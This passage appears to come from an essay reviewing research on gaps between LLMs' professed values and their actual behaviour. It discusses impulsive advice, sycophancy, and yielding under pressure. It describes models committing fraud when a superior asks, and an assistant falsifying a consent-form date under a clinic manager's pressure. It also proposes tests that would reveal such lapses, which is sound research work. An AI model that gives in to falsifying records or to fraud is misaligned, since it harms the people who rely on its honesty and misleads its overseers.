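In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Google researchers Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) looked for gaps between models' professed and actual dispositions when nobody was applying pressure. They turned statements from psychological questionnaires into 2,262 everyday dilemmas about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. For each dilemma, ten people chose between two actions, and 25 models, prompted to commit to one course of action, gave advice in their own words.

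All 25 models rated themselves below the midpoint for impulsiveness, but in dilemmas that divided people, most of the models recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. In a dilemma where all ten people advised waiting, Grok 4 told a user to book a trip to Iceland before a sale ended in five minutes, although the user had not checked their savings or work schedule. A model's description of its own values is therefore poor evidence that it has them, and a lapse under pressure may reveal an existing gap between the values it describes and the values it has.

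Nevertheless, a model typically gave the same recommendation in more than 90% of repeated runs, even when people split almost evenly. Nobody challenged the advice, so we can't tell from this whether a model would keep to it. In terms of the logistic formula, the researchers measured behaviour at zero pressure but didn't measure sensitivity to pressure.

Where at least 80% of people agreed, some leading models recommended the opposite in 15% to 20% of cases, and small models often did little better than chance. These disagreements can help explain later yielding, although the majority's preference is not always the wiser one. In a summary of the work for Google Research under the same title, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and Nezry (2026) note that models often put harmony ahead of standing one's ground in disputes. When a colleague was spreading lies about a user's work, Gemini 3 Flash advised the user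 to let it go, while eight in ten people would have confronted the colleague. A model that gives such advice and then backs down in an argument may be acting on a value that it holds but its developers would not choose.

### Shallow values or a separate weakness

The argument that a model's values are shallow starts from the idea that a value matters most when it is hard to act on. A model that opposes fraud only until a superior asks it to commit fraud has held that value only when doing so was easy. Its behaviour may also depend on morally irrelevant details, such as the AI's name, a story about a bad smell or who is narrating. On this view, pressure only exposes how little the training reached beyond familiar examples, and one would expect the narrow effects that both Anthropic teams describe.

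The opposing case is that susceptibility to pressure is a separate weakness from weakly held values. An employee who signs a false report under pressure from a bullying manager may still value honesty, and may show it by correcting the report the next day. Something similar could be true of a model that regains its independent judgement after four examples, or one that can write the advice it needs. An assistant trained to follow operators may also have learned to comply too broadly while its other values remain intact.

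Each description probably fits some models. Llama 3.2 3B's choices in the irrelevant-story experiment look shallow, since they changed so much when no one was asking for anything. Claude Sonnet 4's values may be better described as narrow, because they guided its advice much more reliably than its actions as an agent.

Training could help distinguish a separate weakness from shallow values. Developers could train a model to resist pressure to lie about a bank's fees, then test whether it also resists pressure to reveal customers' private details. If the model has a separate weakness, it should resist better in both cases, because the training has lowered *s* in general. If its values are shallow, the improvement should be limited mostly to fees and closely related subjects. Anthropic's advice training helped widely, but it covered many ethical problems at once, so it cannot show which explanation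 is right. The low correlations between different sycophancy tests in *PARROT* are some evidence against a single, general weakness.

Researchers could also look at what a model does after it has yielded. The clinic's manager could leave the conversation, and a later task could bring the assistant back to the consent form, where it could correct the date or report it. An assistant that still valued accurate records should often do one or the other. The test would have to continue the same conversation, because in a new one the assistant would not know what it had done. But models tend to continue their own patterns, so having the falsified entry in context would make a correction less likely. An unprompted correction would therefore be good evidence that the assistant still valued accurate records, while a failure to correct the date would be ambiguous.
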